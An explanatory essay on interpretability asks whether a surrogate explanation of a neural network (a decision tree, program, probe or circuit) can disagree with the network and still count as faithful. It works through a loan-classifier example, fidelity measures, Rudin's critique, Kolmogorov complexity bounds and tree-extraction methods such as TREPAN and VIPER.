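# Should a faithful explanation of a neural network be allowed to disagree with it on some inputs?

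## What it means for an explanation to disagree with its network

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes an input in the form of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question turned into codes. It passes these numbers through layers of calculations and produces an output, such as a label, a probability or the next word of a text. The output depends on the network's weights, of which there may be billions. Instead of being picked by hand, the weights are set by a training procedure that adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs fit a large set of examples. After training the weights stay fixed, so the network is a definite function from inputs to outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain that researchers can read every weight exactly and repeat any calculation inside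 the network, but still don't know how it does its job.

One way to explain a neural network f is to build a simpler function g, called a *surrogate*, that imitates it. The main reason to build one, according to Vidal and Ferry (2026) in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, is that a person can reason with the surrogate directly instead of repeatedly querying the network. A bank's compliance officer can read a five-line rule and see whether it uses something the law forbids, which she can't do with a million weights. But g is a different function from f, and the two usually give different answers on some inputs x.

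One kind of surrogate is a decision tree, a flowchart of questions about the input with an answer at each leaf. Each path from the top to a leaf is a rule of the form "if this and this, then that", and *ReasonX* (2026) treats the rule an input follows as the explanation of its answer. Another kind is a program, a short piece of ordinary code that computes what the network, or one part of it, computes. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, favour code because people can read it and a computer can run it in place of the part it explains.

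A linear probe applies a cut-off to a weighted sum of one layer's activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. A researcher trains the probe to read off some property of the input, which tests whether the property is what *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) calls linearly decodable from that layer. A circuit is a piece of the network itself. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a subset of the network's nodes and connections containing at least one path from input to output. The researcher removes everything else and checks whether the circuit still does the task.

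### A loan classifier with eight rows

Suppose a lender trains a small network on three yes/no facts about each applicant: whether they have a steady income, own a home, and have defaulted on a past loan. These inputs allow only eight kinds of applicant, so the whole function fits in a table. The network outputs a probability, and the lender approves the loan if it is 0.5 or above. The surrogate is a single rule that approves the loan if the applicant has a steady income.

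| Row | Steady income | Owns home | Past default | Network's probability | Network's answer | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | 0.98 | approve | approve |
| 2 | yes | no | no | 0.95 | approve | approve |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | 0.88 | approve | approve |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | 0.52 | approve | approve |
| 5 | no | yes | no | 0.31 | decline | decline |
| 6 | no | no | no | 0.10 | decline | decline |
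| 7 | no | no | yes | 0.03 | decline | decline |
| 8 | no | yes | yes | 0.81 | approve | decline |

The rule matches the network on seven rows but not on row 8, where the network approves the loan even though the applicant has no steady income and has defaulted before. A network can pick up a quirk like this when its training examples included very few such applicants.

### How often, and by how much

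The *disagreement rate* is the probability that the two answers differ:

P(g(x) ≠ f(x)), with x drawn from D.

The *evaluation distribution* D specifies which inputs count and how common each one is. *Fidelity* is agreement between the explanation's outputs and the network's. When the outputs come from a fixed list, such as approve and decline, fidelity is one minus the disagreement rate.

If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the disagreement rate is one in eight, or 12.5%, and fidelity is 87.5%. Now suppose that only one applicant in a thousand belongs to row 8 and the other seven rows share the rest equally. The disagreement rate falls to 0.1% and fidelity rises to 99.9%. The network is the same and so is the rule; only D has changed. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, therefore defines fidelity as agreement under a specified distribution, and a bare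 "99.9% fidelity" with no distribution attached doesn't mean much. (How to choose D, and how to find the disagreements inside it, is a subject of its own.)

This way of scoring surrogates is common. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, cites 34 works that compare a surrogate's outputs with the original model's. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) scores a three-level tree by its share of matching predictions, and the "circuit error" of Méloux and colleagues is the same measure as the disagreement rate. In practice, such scores come from a finite list of inputs, which can miss inputs where the surrogate and the network disagree. When row 8 makes up one in a thousand applicants, a random sample of 500 would contain nobody from that row about 61% of the time, and the rule would then score 100%.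 Vidal and Ferry therefore distinguish surrogates that need only match the network on a finite set of instances from those that must match it on every input in the domain.

*Worst-case disagreement* leaves frequency out altogether. It is the largest difference between surrogate and network on any input in a stated set C:

max D(f(x), g(x)), over all x in C,

where D(·,·) now stands for some measure of the distance between two outputs. The formula comes from Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, who used it to compare a model with a trusted reference model. They want C to hold every input the model might conceivably meet, including very improbable ones; their example is a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. In the loan table, count a matching answer as 0 and a differing answer as 1. Worst-case disagreement is then 1 when the rows are equally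 common, and it is still 1 when row 8 is rare. Only striking row 8 from C, on the ground that no such applicant can exist, would bring it to 0. Wei and colleagues don't treat a large value as a verdict, since two models can differ for good reasons, but as grounds for looking at the input that produced it.

Final answers throw information away. As Burger points out, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both turn into the same "yes", and in the table row 4 scrapes through at 0.52 while row 1 sails through at 0.98. To compare probabilities the surrogate needs some of its own, so let the rule give 0.9 to applicants with a steady income and 0.1 to everyone else. On row 4 the two functions now stand 0.38 apart, although their answers match. On row 8 they are 0.71 apart. Burger averages the squared difference, (g(x) − f(x))², over the evaluation distribution, and the results for both distributions look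 like this:

| Measure | All rows equally common | Row 8 one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| Mean squared difference in probability | 0.088 | 0.029 |
| Worst-case disagreement, answers | 1 | 1 |
| Worst-case disagreement, probabilities | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The disagreement rate shrinks by a factor of 125, but the squared difference shrinks only by a factor of three. Most of the remaining squared difference comes from row 4, which never counted toward the disagreement rate.

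### Same answers by different routes

All of these measures compare outputs, so a surrogate can score well on every one and still misdescribe what happens inside the network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and they reserve *fidelity* for how well an explanation mimics the model's decisions.

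Two procedures with different steps reproduce the network's answers on all eight rows of the loan table. The first checks whether the applicant has both a home and a past default, then approves if that check came out "yes" or if the applicant has a steady income. The second checks whether the applicant has an income or a home, checks whether the applicant has an income or a past default, and approves if both checks came out "yes". The two procedures agree on every row, so their disagreement rate under any distribution and their worst-case disagreement are both zero.

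The two procedures are not interchangeable, though. Suppose an engineer wants to remove the fault in row 8. If the network runs the first procedure, she can hold the first check at "no", which leaves only the sensible income rule. If it runs the second, holding the first check at "no" declines every applicant. Anyone who wants to edit the network, or predict the effect of an edit, needs to know which procedure it runs, and the table doesn't show this.

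The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew this distinction some four decades ago, before modern neural networks. He called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm built from the same basic operations. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, note that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, checks only for weak equivalence.

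In trained networks the gap is easy to find. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network on XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and tried every possible circuit inside it. They found 85 circuits with zero circuit error, and each had on average more than 500 readings as a combination of logic gates that fitted its activations. Most of these explanations contradict one another. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random starting point. Two of the runs did the same task with 99% and 97% accuracy, but in one a single attention head (a component that moves information between words) was enough to carry the answer, and in the other it took five. The paper also constructs a pair of small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose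 input–output behaviour is identical at a fixed delay, so no number of input–output trials at that delay can tell them apart. Recording one interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

A halfway test is to change the input and see whether both systems react alike. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, ran this test on eleven language models to learn when an open model can stand in for a closed one. They deleted one sentence at a time from yes/no reading questions and recorded how far each model's preference between the two answers shifted. Across pairs of models, the median r² (the share of variation in one model that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for) was 0.72 for the preferences and 0.45 for the shifts. Even the 0.72 slightly overstates how similar the models are, because two models that mostly get the answers right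 will agree for that reason alone. For one pair, r² fell from 0.66 on all the questions to 0.42 on the "true" questions and 0.35 on the "false" ones.

Comparing internal activity is not automatically better, because two systems can be similar inside in a respect that has little to do with how they reach their answers. Attention patterns, which record how heavily each word draws on the others, matched closely between the open models (median r² of 0.90), but one model's attention pattern predicted almost nothing about how another model reacted to the deletions.

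Jacovi and Goldberg trace the habit of treating fidelity as evidence of faithfulness to an assumption common in the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The two loan procedures show that models can make the same predictions with different reasoning. But models that use the same reasoning must make the same predictions, because a procedure that followed the network step by step could not end in a different answer. Row 8 therefore proves that the one-line rule leaves out something the network does, while the seven matching rows prove rather little about how the network handles them. Whether the omission disqualifies the rule as an explanation is disputed.

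Measuring faithfulness directly means comparing the explanation's intermediate steps with the network's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful, over a given distribution of data, to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer closely match the network's own. Faithfulness in this sense is a matter of degree and, like fidelity, depends on the distribution. Other researchers use other criteria, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that three of them can rank the same explanations differently, so a faithfulness score needs to be reported with its criterion.

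Jacovi and Goldberg noted in 2020 that the terms had no standard meaning, and that hasn't changed much. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "behavioural faithfulness" to mean matching outputs, which is fidelity. Vidal and Ferry's "faithful surrogates" match the network's every output, so they have perfect fidelity, but they may compute those outputs differently.

Neither property depends on being right about the world. If applicants in row 8 nearly always fail to repay, the one-line rule makes better lending decisions than the network, but the mismatch still counts against the rule's fidelity. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports the reverse case in regression tasks, where the output is a quantity rather than a label. Linear surrogates tracked a network's outputs closely but predicted the real data worse than the network did, and sometimes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

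### What counts as simple

A surrogate that copied the network weight for weight would have perfect fidelity and explain nothing, so any score for agreement needs to be paired with a score for simplicity. The usual measures for decision trees are depth (the most questions any input has to pass through) and the number of leaves. Programs are measured by length, circuits by the number of edges (connections kept), and linear models, including probes, by the number of active features (those with nonzero weight). These are all proxies for how easily a person can follow the explanation, and they can mislead. For example, Hayes and colleagues let their programs call spaCy, a large library for processing language, so a program of a few lines may depend on a lot of code that isn't counted in its length.

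Vidal and Ferry write the choice of a surrogate as a single minimisation:

minimise L(g, f) + λR(g),

where L measures how badly g matches f, R measures how complicated g is, and λ sets the price of each unit of complication. In the loan case let L be the disagreement rate and R the number of leaves. The one-line rule is a tree with depth 1, two leaves and one active feature. A tree that matches all eight rows has to ask about income, then about the home, then about the past default, which gives it depth 3, four leaves and three active features. With equally common rows the small tree costs 0.125 + 2λ and the full tree costs 4λ, so the small tree wins once λ exceeds 0.0625. With row 8 at one in a thousand it wins once λ exceeds 0.0005. Almost any taste for simplicity will then drop row 8, the one row where the network lends to someone the lender would turn away.

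## Whether disagreement disqualifies an explanation

Some researchers would deny that a rule which drops row 8 explains the network at all. The best-known argument for this view is in Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin writes that explanations of a black box (a model too complicated, or too secret, for people to follow) "must be wrong". She argues that a surrogate which matches the network on every input is the same model, so people can use it instead of the network. Any other surrogate misdescribes the network somewhere. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a judge or doctor who can't tell which tenth has little reason to trust any of them, or the network they explain. Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions developers should train models that people can read from the start.

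The dilemma's point about perfect surrogates is a weak objection. If the lender had a readable rule that matched its network on every applicant, it could switch to the rule, which would be good news. The rule would still work as an explanation, for instance for a regulator who wants to know how the network treated last year's applicants.

The other half depends on whether people can find the tenth of inputs on which the explanation and the network disagree. Someone explaining a decision that the network has already made can run both models on that applicant and discard the explanation if the answers differ. This check doesn't help someone who needs to know in advance what the network will do on untried inputs. Rudin's worry therefore still applies to anyone who makes a safety claim, which is a statement about what a network won't do or how rarely it will do it.

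A surrogate can also match the model's output for the wrong reason, which Rudin considers the more important problem. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in parole and bail decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to reproduce the output of a model that doesn't use it. Rudin thinks this may well be what happened, and she would rather people called such surrogates "summaries of predictions". Her argument would apply just as well to a surrogate with 100% fidelity, so it is an argument about faithfulness, and I think it is stronger than the dilemma.

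Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, question Rudin's reasoning for building readable models but don't dispute the advice itself. They accept that her complaint may hold for methods that use only inputs and outputs, as ProPublica's did, but think it fails for methods that use the model's internals. Their evidence is a check that Adebayo and colleagues ran on saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier. Some kinds of map passed and others failed. This evidence is rather weak, because a map can respond to the features that matter and still poorly explain how the network uses them.

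Their point about incomplete explanations is better. If a map shows that a classifier relies on something irrelevant, the developer learns that the classifier is faulty, however much the map leaves out. A complete explanation might even be so long that the developer misses the fault.

Crook and colleagues also doubt that a readable replacement always exists. Rudin argues that when many different models do a task about equally well (a "Rashomon set"), at least one of them will usually be simple. Crook and colleagues reply that she hasn't shown that these sets are usually large or that the large ones contain a simple model. They add that even if a simple model exists, finding it could take far too long. How much this matters depends on the data. For tables of meaningful facts about people, Rudin has good evidence, since a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts re-arrest as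 accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A lender with eight kinds of applicant should probably follow her advice and use a simple model. For images and language, deep networks overtook decades of work on hand-built features, and nobody has a readable list of rules that can hold a conversation, so people have to explain the network they have.

### When a simpler surrogate has to differ

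Rudin asserts that explanations must be wrong, and Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves something close to it. The proof uses a measure of simplicity called Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function g, written K(g), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g correctly on every input:

K(g) = min { |p| : U(p, x) = g(x) for all x },

where |p| is the length of the program p, and U is a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. Switching to a different universal computer changes K by at most a constant, which is the same for every function.

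Rao's *complexity gap theorem* is that if K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the computer, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x. To prove it, suppose that g is that much simpler than f and still agrees with it on every input. Two functions that agree on every input are the same function, so the shortest program for g, which is K(g) bits long, also computes f. The shortest program for f can't be longer than this one, so K(f) ≤ K(g). That contradicts the starting assumption that K(g) is smaller, so g must differ from f somewhere. (With a single fixed computer the proof works even if c is zero.)

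The theorem is true, but it follows almost directly from the definition and is easy to overinterpret. "Simpler" here means shorter than the shortest exact program for f, which may be much shorter than the network's weights. A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 billion bits, but if it only reports whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones, a one-line program computes exactly the same function. In Rao's framework, any function with a short program has an exact explanation of the same length. So Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" is false for some very large networks.

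No algorithm can compute K(f) in general. Finding a short exact program proves that K(f) is small, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is large. Rao argues that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, human-readable explanations and negligible error all at once. That is plausible for a rule meant to cover every system anyone might build, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether a particular network has a short exact explanation.

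A short program can also be useless to a reader. Suppose a researcher trains a network on examples from a small script and fixes every random choice in advance. A program that reruns the script, repeats the training and applies the resulting network computes f exactly, and it may be far shorter than the weights. Despite its low Kolmogorov complexity and perfect fidelity, this program doesn't explain how the network reaches its answers.

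The theorem also guarantees only one differing input. If the inputs are strings of 20 bits, that could be one input in about a million, and it could be one that never comes up. For example, a network might decline every applicant who could exist and follow an arbitrary lookup table for impossible ones. The explanation "always decline" is much simpler and matches the network with probability one. This is a counterexample to Rao's lemma that every simpler explanation has some average error even when the distribution omits some inputs. The lemma requires the assumption that every input has some chance of turning up.

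Rao's counting argument shows that for nearly all yes/no functions picked at random, any explanation up to roughly 18% as long as the function's full table of answers disagrees with the function on at least a quarter of inputs. Rao claims this for any explanation that is simpler by a modest margin, but that can't be right, since someone could copy three quarters of the table, guess the rest and be wrong on only about an eighth of inputs. In any case, trained networks are not random tables, because if they were, they would do no better than chance on examples they hadn't seen.

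Rao's analysis is more helpful on how much a given tolerance for disagreement can simplify the surrogate. Suppose a network has d inputs, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and its output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. Dividing each input's range into m equal parts gives mᵈ cells, and the surrogate can give one fixed answer per cell, the network's output at the centre. No point in a cell is further than √d/(2m) from the centre, so worst-case disagreement is at most L√d/(2m). With ten inputs and L = 1, keeping it below 0.1 takes 16 parts per input and about 1.1 trillion cells. Allowing 0.2 takes eight parts and about 1.1 billion cells, so doubling the tolerance reduces the number of cells about a thousandfold. These counts are upper limits, and a particular network may need far fewer cells. One with constant output, for example, needs only one.

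### Models that are false in detail

Even if a readable surrogate has to differ from its network, it could still be a good explanation, because scientists often explain things with false models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to the amount of gas n and its temperature T, with R a constant. It treats the gas as particles that don't interact. Physicists still use it, even though the van der Waals equation, which accounts for the interactions between real molecules, is more accurate.

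The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such devices "felicitous falsehoods". *True Enough* (Elgin, 2004) argues that they are useful because they give people access to features that the falsehoods share with the facts. *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (Elgin, 2022) goes further and argues that scientists should leave certain features out of a model, because too much information hides the pattern.

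This doesn't excuse every error, though. In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik distinguishes an idealization, which is a false assumption, from the idealized model that scientists build with it. The assumption that gas particles never interact can be flatly false, but the gas law should still be approximately true of the gases it explains. Similarly, "the network adds up weighted features" can be a false description of how the network works, provided that the surrogate's outputs stay close to the network's over the range of inputs where people use the surrogate. Some philosophers insist that a genuine explanation contains only truths and that idealizations merely help people reach it. Potochnik disagrees, but notes that both sides require some accuracy, so neither would accept a surrogate with large errors.

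Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, applies the idea directly to surrogates. He responds to an objection with three premises: the surrogate computes a different function from the network, it matches the network imperfectly, and anything with both faults probably gives no significant understanding. He grants the first two but rejects the third, since the gas law has both faults and still gives significant understanding.

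His main example is LIME, a method that explains one decision at a time. LIME takes an input, such as a loan application, makes many altered copies, has the network classify each one, and fits a linear model to the resulting classifications, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. In one case, LIME showed that a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The linear model worked nothing like the classifier, but people who saw the result could correctly understand part of why the classifier would fail on other photographs.

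Fleisher thinks LIME's falsehoods serve the same purposes as those in good scientific models. They simplify the model, set the influence of unimportant features to zero, and bring out the pattern that people care about. To explain why vampire bats share food, biologists similarly use a model in which the bat population is infinite and reproduces asexually.

The comparison with physics is weakest when it comes to knowing where the model stops working. Physicists know when to trust the gas law. Sullivan (2024) points out in *SIDEs* that they can write a more accurate law as a series of correction terms and check that the corrections become vanishingly small at low pressure and high temperature. At high pressure they switch to another equation. LIME users usually have no such guide, and a network's behaviour can change abruptly. For example, rows 7 and 8 of the loan table differ only in whether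 the applicant owns a home. Fleisher concedes that LIME often disagrees with SHAP, another method for scoring features, and that successful uses may be rare so far. He claims only that they are possible in principle.

Sullivan wants a test that separates useful falsehoods from misleading ones, and contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, its builders assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and they later removed the assumption. On the theory of idealization that she adopts, a model may distort only what makes no difference to the result. She offers three ways to check this for a surrogate:

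- **Map:** the surrogate gives the same answer as the network on every input.
- **Elimination:** for a given decision, removing any of the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant leaves the network's answer unchanged.
- **Probability:** one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

The loan table shows how far apart these can be. The one-line rule treats home ownership and past default as irrelevant. Take "removing" a feature to mean overwriting it with either value. For the four kinds of applicant with a steady income, the network approves whatever the other two facts are, so elimination holds. For the four without one it fails every time, because some change to home ownership or default always flips the answer. When row 8 is one applicant in a thousand, the rule therefore fails elimination for about 43% of applicants, despite its 99.9% fidelity. (A gentler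 test, which drew replacement values only from common kinds of applicant, would find far fewer failures.)

Sullivan assesses LIME and SHAP unfavorably. In one comparison she cites, the best method reached only about 85% agreement with the network. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination directly, but Slack and colleagues had made both methods hide the feature that mattered most to a classifier. So although the idealization argument shows that a surrogate can disagree with its network and still explain it, the builder of a particular surrogate has to test whether it does.

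### Grading instead of passing or failing

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail a strict test of faithfulness. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and will disagree with the model on some inputs. As with Rao's theorem, there is an exception, since an explanation need not lose anything if the network computes something simple. They complain that researchers keep publishing counterexamples to show that particular methods are unfaithful, when every method should be expected to have them. They include models that are supposedly readable by design. Many researchers took attention patterns to be a built-in explanation of language models until experiments cast doubt on this.

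Jacovi and Goldberg want a way to tell when a method is faithful enough to be useful. They suggest grading its faithfulness separately for each model and task, or for each region of the input space, but leave the exact formula as an open problem. Grading by region works well for the loan rule, which has perfect fidelity for applicants with a steady income and 75% for those without, if all rows are equally common. A lender could use the rule to predict the network's answers for the first group and look more closely at the second. Jacovi and Goldberg are too dismissive of counterexamples in one respect, because a single counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that a network never does a certain thing.

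Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, add that agreement with the data is only one of several virtues. An explanation should also be falsifiable, meaning that it makes predictions which could turn out wrong. It should be simple, which could mean that it refers to few things, that it has a short description or that it has low Kolmogorov complexity. It should be fruitful, which they define as the probability it gives to observations that nobody had when they devised it. And it should be hard to vary, so that no small edit improves the score

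log(accuracy) − complexity,

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data used to build it.

This score treats rare disagreements quite differently from the way the disagreement rate does. Claiming that the network always follows the income rule gives row 8 a probability of zero, which makes the score infinitely bad, so the rule needs an error rate. Suppose the data has one record for each row and the rule allows for an error one time in eight. Its log accuracy, in base 2, is then about −4.3 bits. An exception for row 8 would raise this to zero. Describing the exception takes three bits to pick out one row of eight and a little more to mark it as an exception, so adding it leaves the score roughly the same. Now suppose there are a thousand records, with one from row 8, and the rule allows for one error in a thousand. The exception now saves 11.4 bits and takes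 about as many bits to describe as before, so it is clearly worth adding. Trading the disagreement rate against the number of leaves gave the opposite result, because making row 8 rarer made it easier to drop.

### Writing down what the explanation is for

Anyone building or judging a surrogate should therefore first write down what it is for. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) argues that not understanding a medical model is a problem only to the extent that it gets in the way of some purpose, so people should name the purpose before choosing a remedy. Sullivan's procedure also starts by naming the purpose. For surrogates, it helps to distinguish five uses, each stated here as a sentence the lender might write when row 8 is one applicant in a thousand.

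| Use | What the lender writes down |
|---|---|
| A hypothesis to test | "The network seems to go by income. Let's look for applicants where it doesn't." |
| An average | "The network approves about 57% of applicants." |
| A bound on a rare event | "Fewer than one applicant in 10,000 gets a loan with no income and a past default." |
| A claim about every input | "The network never approves anyone who has neither an income nor a home." |
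| A claim about why the network acts | "The network declined this applicant because they had no steady income." |

Disagreement with the network does little harm to an explanation used as a hypothesis. If the rule fails on a row, the lender knows where to look next. Fleisher's defence is strongest for this use, and so is the point by Crook and colleagues that an incomplete explanation can expose a fault. A hypothesis needs to be falsifiable and fruitful. Rudin's objection is weak here because nobody is relying on the rule yet.

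The disagreement rate is the right measure when the explanation is used to estimate an average, such as the approval rate. Only applicants on whom the two models disagree can make their approval rates differ, so the gap between those rates can't exceed the disagreement rate. The rule approves 57.1% of applicants and the network approves 57.2%. The complexity gap theorem hardly matters here, because disagreement on one input barely changes an average unless that input is common.

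Every instance of a rare event can fall among the inputs where the surrogate and the network disagree. Under the income rule, nobody without an income gets a loan, so the rule implies a rate of zero for loans to people with no income and a past default. The true rate is one in a thousand, ten times the lender's limit, yet the rule can still have 99.9% fidelity. In general, the true rate can be as high as the surrogate's figure plus the disagreement rate. Rudin's worry about the bad tenth therefore applies just as strongly to a bad thousandth. The idealization argument doesn't help, because a rare case is the kind of detail that an idealized model leaves out. Jacovi and Goldberg's grading by region does help, provided that the lender tests this group of applicants directly.

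A surrogate that disagrees with the network on some inputs can still support a claim about every input, depending on the direction of the disagreements. The income rule's failure on row 8 is an *unsafe-side disagreement*, meaning that the rule implies the network behaves safely when it doesn't. A rule that approves anyone with an income or a home also disagrees with the network on one row in eight, but on row 5, where the rule approves and the network declines. Whenever this rule declines, so does the network, so the lender can conclude that the network never approves anyone with neither an income nor a home. The complexity gap theorem therefore doesn't rule out such claims for every surrogate much simpler than the network, because even if a simpler surrogate has to disagree with the network somewhere, its builder can sometimes choose the direction.

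Even perfect agreement with a network doesn't establish why it acts as it does, as Rudin's COMPAS example shows. In the loan table, an applicant from row 5 has a home, no steady income and no past default. The income rule correctly predicts that the network will decline them, but lack of income alone doesn't explain the decision, because the network would have approved the same applicant if they had defaulted on a loan. To explain the network's decisions, the lender needs evidence about what it responds to, such as from Sullivan's elimination test, or about its internal steps. Helpfulness to users isn't enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

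## Extracting a decision tree

An ordinary tree-growing algorithm starts with examples and their correct answers. It finds the question that best separates the answers, splits the examples by it, and repeats this within each group. To imitate a network, the builder replaces the correct answers with the network's own. The builder can also make up new inputs and have the network label them. This helps most near the bottom of the tree, where an ordinary algorithm has to choose each question based on the few examples that reach that point.

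Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced this approach in the mid-1990s with an algorithm called TREPAN. It starts with a single leaf and keeps splitting whichever leaf n has the largest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the share of inputs that end up at the leaf, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. The product is the leaf's contribution to the disagreement rate, so TREPAN always works on the leaf that causes the most disagreement. It gathers at least 1,000 examples that reach the leaf, making up as many as it needs, and looks for the best question. This can take the form "are at least m of these n conditions true?" TREPAN stops splitting a leaf once it is 95% confident that the network gives the same answer to at least 95% of the inputs there. In the experiments,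 it also stopped the whole tree at 15 questions.

Suppose the rows in the loan example are equally common and TREPAN has already split on income. The "yes" leaf contributes nothing to the disagreement rate and the "no" leaf contributes 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, so TREPAN splits the "no" leaf. Testing whether "owns home" and "past default" are both true separates row 8 from the leaf's other rows. The finished tree matches the network on every row and has three leaves, one fewer than a tree that tests one fact at a time.

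If row 8 is one applicant in a thousand, it accounts for only 0.2% of applicants without an income, well below the 5% that the stopping rule ignores. But TREPAN generates extra inputs by drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the training data. About 43% of applicants own a home and 43% have a past default, so about 18% of the generated applicants without an income have both. TREPAN would therefore keep splitting and find row 8. Drawing features separately also produces combinations that could never occur, and the tree may waste splits on them.

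Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on small networks for four tasks. On held-out examples, the trees agreed with their networks 95.9% of the time for predicting politicians' party from their votes, 94.1% for heart disease, 92.4% for finding protein-coding DNA and 85.7% for recognising promoters, which are stretches of DNA that switch genes on. The trees also predicted the true answers better than trees grown directly from the data. For heart disease, TREPAN's trees were right 81.8% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the standard algorithm C4.5 and 84.5% for the networks. On the protein-coding task, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5's. These are good results for such small trees, but a tree that disagrees with its network on one promoter example in seven can't support a strong safety claim.

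*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) adds a guarantee to this approach and applies it to BERT-based language models in a case study of gender bias. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The algorithm, TREPAC, estimates how many examples and questions it needs to keep the disagreement rate below a chosen limit with high probability. The limit applies to the whole distribution that the examples come from, so the tree can still disagree with the network on every input in a rare group like row 8.

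### How much agreement extra leaves buy

Each extra level can double the number of leaves in the tree, and the gain in fidelity soon shrinks. *ReasonX* measured this on the task of predicting from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Its tree imitated XGBoost, a large ensemble of trees, so the results are only a rough guide to neural networks.

| Depth of surrogate | Most leaves possible | Fidelity | Disagreement rate |
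|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 16 | 94.0% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 32 | 94.8% | 5.2% |

Adding a fourth level to the tree reduces its disagreement with the network by 1.9 percentage points, and adding a fifth reduces it by only 0.8. In deeper trees, fidelity plateaus while the number of leaves keeps growing exponentially.

A cheaper option is a local tree, which imitates the model only near one input. For each person, *ReasonX* generated 10,000 similar people by keeping categories such as occupation type fixed and varying the numerical features by up to one standard deviation. At depth 3, the local trees usually agreed with the model more often than the global ones did:

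| Dataset | Global tree | Local trees (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| South German Credit | 76.7% | 95.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 98.3% | 87.4% |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | 92.1% | 99.4% |
| Australian Credit Approval | 90.5% | 99.1% |

The two columns use different evaluation distributions, so they aren't directly comparable. In Give Me Some Credit, 93% of borrowers belong to one class, and a global tree that always predicted that class would probably match the model on most of them. Local fidelity can overstate a tree's usefulness in the same way. For 35% of the South German applicants, the local tree had no path to the opposite decision, which *ReasonX* attributes to neighbourhoods too narrow to reach the model's decision boundary. If a model gives everyone in a neighbourhood the same answer, a tree with a single leaf has perfect fidelity there, but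 the applicant can't learn from it what would change the decision.

### Running the tree instead of the network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use trees for a different purpose. Their networks control something, such as the paddle in a video game, by choosing an action in each state. A tree that imitates such a network faces an extra difficulty, because its own mistakes can lead it into states that the network never visits. Examples from the network's games wouldn't tell the tree how to recover. Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore collects its examples from the tree's own games:

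1. Run the current tree and record the states it visits. (In the first round, run the network.)
2. Label each state with the action the network would choose there, and add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
3. Give each state s the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), taking the minimum over all actions a. V(s) is the future reward if the network plays on from s, and Q(s, a) is the future reward if the player takes action a and the network then takes over.
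4. Draw a new set of examples in proportion to these weights and fit a new tree to them.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best in validation.

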